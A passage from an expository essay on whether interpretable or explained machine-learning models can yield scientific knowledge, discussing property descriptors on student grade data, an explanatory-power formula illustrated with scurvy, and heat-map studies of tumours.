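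In a traditional scientific model, each part stands for something, as m₁ in Newton's law of gravity stands for a mass. A single weight in a neural network stands for nothing in particular, but the whole network can still represent something. Statistical theory specifies what a perfect model would output under a given scoring rule. If the rule is squared error, it would output the average outcome for all cases with the same inputs. A model that comes close to perfect can therefore be used to estimate those averages.

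Their example uses the records of students in Portugal, which contain grades from 0 to 20 in mathematics and Portuguese, and 30 other facts about each student. A teacher wants to know how the two grades are related. The simplest model is a straight line, in which each extra point in Portuguese goes with an extra 0.77 points in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). But the line predicts rather badly, with a mean squared error of 16.0 on new students, compared with 8.9 for a neural network that uses all the other information.

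Freiesleben and colleagues use the network to answer the teacher's question in four steps:

1. They state the question as a quantity in the population, here the average mathematics grade of students with a given Portuguese grade.
2. They show that anyone could calculate this quantity from a perfect model, together with knowledge of how the inputs occur together.
3. They do the calculation with the real network and real data.
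4. They estimate how far the result might be from the true value.

For the second step, they average the network's predictions over students who share a Portuguese grade:

answer(p) = average of the network's predictions for students whose Portuguese grade is p

Freiesleben and colleagues call a calculation of this kind a property descriptor. It must give exactly the right answer when applied to a perfect model, and a small error in the model must cause only a small error in the answer. When calculated from a limited sample, it must be right on average. The cases it uses must also be realistic, which is difficult when some kinds of student are rare. Few students scored below 8 in Portuguese, so Freiesleben and colleagues added copies of the records with the Portuguese grade moved up or down by one to three points. They reasoned that a student's performance varies about that much from day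 to day, and that teachers grade inconsistently. The approach also assumes that the records are independent samples from a single population.

The answer can be wrong for two reasons. The real network isn't perfect, which causes model error, and the average covers a limited number of students, which causes estimation error. To measure both, the researchers resample the data, retrain the network, repeat the calculation many times and see how much the answer varies. The interval is

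answer ± t × √(variance of the answer)

where t is about 2 for a 95% interval. For students with Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, the interval was narrow, and mathematics grades rose with Portuguese grades. Outside that range it was wide. Most of the uncertainty came from the network and not from the averaging.

These intervals are an improvement on heat maps, which usually have none, but they can still be too narrow. If every retrained network makes the same mistake, their answers will agree closely and be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are valid only if the procedure is unbiased, and that resampling may underestimate the variation.

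The method also removes the disagreement between the two scurvy networks. Both give an average prediction of 32 cases for ships at ten weeks, because the question is now about ships and both networks are accurate for the ships in the logs.

Another of their methods, conditional feature importance, measures how much worse a model predicts after someone scrambles one input while preserving its relationship with the others. In both scurvy networks, the score is zero for weeks at sea and for weeks without fresh food, because each determines the other. In the logs, neither input adds information to the other, but this does not mean that food has nothing to do with scurvy. For the Portuguese grade, the 90% interval for the importance score did not include zero, so the grade probably carries some information about mathematics that the rest of the student's record lacks.

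Many popular explanations don't meet the conditions. The usual versions of SHAP and LIME run a model on unrealistic cases, such as a ship ten weeks from port that ran out of fresh food yesterday. An auditor might want to know what the network predicts for such a ship, but the logs contain no evidence about what would happen to its crew. Freiesleben and colleagues add that two methods that estimate the same property must converge as the data grow, so if they continue to disagree, they are estimating different properties.

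The properties are only associations. To estimate from school records how much tutoring in Portuguese would improve students' mathematics, a researcher would have to assume, among other things, that the records include every important common cause of tutoring and good grades. The data alone can't confirm this assumption.

Freiesleben and colleagues also claim only modest benefits for their method. A researcher could estimate the average mathematics grade directly from the data, without a network, and early comparisons suggest that other statistical methods may be better at standard tasks such as ranking inputs by importance. The method makes more sense when someone has already trained a good model, or when the model was built with data and expertise that the researcher lacks, as with AlphaFold. It is harder to apply to images, because nobody knows how to turn a question about tumours into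 a quantity defined on pixels.

Oh and Jin's argument does not contradict any of this. They deny that reliability and faithfulness can establish a phenomenon's causes or mechanisms, and an average is neither a cause nor a mechanism. But the average describes the students as well as the network, so a fact about a model can be evidence about nature without a new experiment, provided that the researcher wants an association and has met the conditions.

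### Predictions that separate rivals

Boge and Mosig require a test of claims about causes and mechanisms. If researchers use an explained model to propose an explanation of a phenomenon, that explanation should predict something new that rival explanations don't.

The British navy gave all its sailors a daily ration of lemons from 1797 to prevent scurvy, but the remedy kept failing unpredictably for more than a century. Boiling lemon juice to preserve it or storing it in copper made it much less effective, and West Indian limes worked less well than Mediterranean lemons. None of this should have mattered if any citrus juice could prevent scurvy, so the failures were evidence that prevention depended on a particular substance abundant in fresh lemons, which turned out to be vitamin C.

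Boge and Mosig measure how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E with a formula that the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger developed:

explanatory power = [P(H|E) − P(H|not E)] / [P(H|E) + P(H|not E)]

P(H|E) is the probability of the hypothesis if the evidence turns up, and P(H|not E) is its probability if the evidence doesn't. The score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means H explains the evidence perfectly, 0 means H is irrelevant to it, and −1 means H would perfectly explain its absence.

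Suppose scientists think it equally likely that scurvy comes from a lack of fresh food and that it comes from being at sea. They send out the supply ship and see whether the crew stays healthy. The probability of a healthy crew is 0.9 if the food hypothesis is true and 0.1 if the sea hypothesis is true. Imagine 100 such cases:

| | Crew stays healthy | Crew gets scurvy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
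| Lack of fresh food is the cause | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Being at sea is the cause | 5 | 45 | 50 |

If the crew stays healthy, the probability of the food hypothesis rises to 45/50, or 0.9. If the crew gets scurvy, it falls to 5/50, or 0.1. The explanatory power of the food hypothesis for a healthy crew is therefore (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, and that of the sea hypothesis is −0.8.

If the scientists instead read the log of one more ordinary voyage, both hypotheses give scurvy the same probability. Whatever happened to the crew, each hypothesis therefore stays at a probability of 0.5 and has an explanatory power of 0. The formula quantifies Oh and Jin's point that more data of the same kind can't distinguish between the two networks.

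Boge and Mosig say that new evidence can rule out one hypothesis in favor of its rival under three conditions. Both hypotheses must explain the existing evidence. They must be incompatible, or at least accepting one must leave the other with nothing to explain. And the favored hypothesis must explain the new evidence almost perfectly, while the other explains the absence of that evidence almost perfectly. With a score of 0.8, the supply ship would count strongly against the sea hypothesis but not quite rule it out. Boge and Mosig prefer this gradual approach to Karl Popper's idea that a single contrary result refutes a theory.

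A high score doesn't mean that a hypothesis is probably true. If the food hypothesis had started with a probability of 0.1, a healthy crew would give it an explanatory power of about 0.95 but raise its probability only to 0.5. Many hypotheses that come from explained models start with a low probability, so they may need to pass several tests.

The scientists also have to think of the right rival hypotheses. If the supply ship brought clean water as well as fresh food, a third hypothesis, that stale water causes scurvy, would predict a healthy crew just as well. In real research, scientists also have to estimate probabilities like the 0.9 and the 0.1. The formula is most useful as a check before paying for an experiment, because an experiment can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same result.

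### Two studies of tumours

Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues, in *A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, turned a similar requirement into a procedure for medical images. They distinguish tissue from the data an instrument collects from it. A network receives the data and produces both a diagnosis and something people can interpret, such as a heat map. An explanation, in their framework, is a hypothesis that connects the heat map with the tissue and must predict what further experiments on the same tissue will show, so the heat map alone does not count as one.

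In one study, a network decided whether infrared images of unstained tissue contained a tumour and mapped the areas that mattered most to its decision. The researchers hypothesised that these areas were the tumour. One rival hypothesis was that the network was responding to bright pixels. People can't recognise a tumour in infrared data of this kind, so looking at the images again wouldn't have settled the matter. The researchers instead compared the maps with tissue stained with hematoxylin and eosin, the dyes pathologists ordinarily use, and the results agreed with the tumour hypothesis. Others could test it further by cutting out the highlighted areas with a laser and looking for mutations that drive cancer.

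This was a proper test, since it could have given the opposite result. But Boge and Mosig point out that it improved understanding of the network rather than of cancer. Pathologists already knew what tumours were, and the researchers found that the network had learned to detect them.

In Ruhr University Bochum's *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions* (2022), researcher Axel Mosig says he hopes to use the approach to distinguish tumour subtypes that need different treatments. Microsatellite instability marks one such subtype. Biologists think it develops as follows. A cell loses the ability to correct certain copying errors in its DNA, and the errors accumulate in short repetitive stretches called microsatellites. Some of these lie within genes, so the cell makes abnormal proteins. The immune system recognises the proteins as foreign, and immune cells move into the tumour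 in a distinctive pattern.

Sophia Wagner and others trained a network to recognise these tumours, and the eight heat maps it produced fitted this mechanism. Here the explanation does concern the disease, but Boge and Mosig object that nearly all of it came from what biologists already knew.

If the maps had highlighted the edges of the slides, pathologists would have blamed the network and kept the mechanism. Since a poor fit would not have counted against the mechanism, the good fit is only weak evidence for it. If the maps had consistently highlighted a kind of cell that the mechanism does not include, biologists would have had a new hypothesis to test on fresh tissue.

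The caffeine study met Boge and Mosig's standard, but *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* reports that such tests are rare in pathology. The paper looks at several studies whose heat maps support testable hypotheses, and finds that the researchers have mostly not tested those hypotheses systematically.

It also suggests a way to form hypotheses about causes. A network could produce two maps of a piece of lung, one showing tumour and the other showing tar. If both appeared, doctors might hypothesise that smoking had caused the cancer. A chemist could test the map by checking whether the tar was really there, but finding tar beside a tumour wouldn't show that the tar caused it, because many smokers have tar in their lungs and no cancer. For that, the doctors would have to rely on the separate evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

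### Does an interpretable model avoid the problem?

An interpretable model removes the doubt about faithfulness but not the doubt about the world. If a researcher replaced the two scurvy networks with the two formulas that they compute, both would be perfectly readable, and the logs would still give no reason to prefer either. They would fit a third formula equally well:

cases = 2 × (weeks at sea − 2) + 2 × weeks without fresh food

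Any two multipliers that add up to 4 fit these logs equally well. A program that fits a linear model to the logs may report one pair, but which pair it reports depends on the program, not on the ships.

Readability does make testing easier. A researcher can see from the written formulas that they disagree only when the two inputs stop varying together, which suggests that a supply ship would be worth sending. A failed test is also easier to interpret. When a hypothesis from an opaque network fails, the explanation may have misdescribed the network, or the network may have learned something that isn't a cause, whereas with a readable formula only the second is possible.

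These advantages matter little if the model predicts badly. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend readable models in science whenever they predict very well, but warn that conclusions from a poorly fitting model are unreliable, however clear they are. In the student data, a linear model that used every input had a mean squared error of 12.4, lower than the straight line's 16.0 but well above the network's 8.9. Each of its coefficients has a clear meaning, but the model misses part of the pattern they are supposed to describe.

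A designer can also build knowledge about causes into a model. Suppose a physician designs a scurvy model in which only food can affect the prediction. This rules out mistaking weeks at sea for the cause, and a faithful explanation of the model will correctly show that food matters. Oh and Jin reply that the physician put that fact into the model, so nobody has discovered it there. The design guarantees only what the physician specified. The model could predict every outbreak correctly by multiplying the weeks without fresh food by 4, without containing anything that corresponds to vitamin C or collagen.
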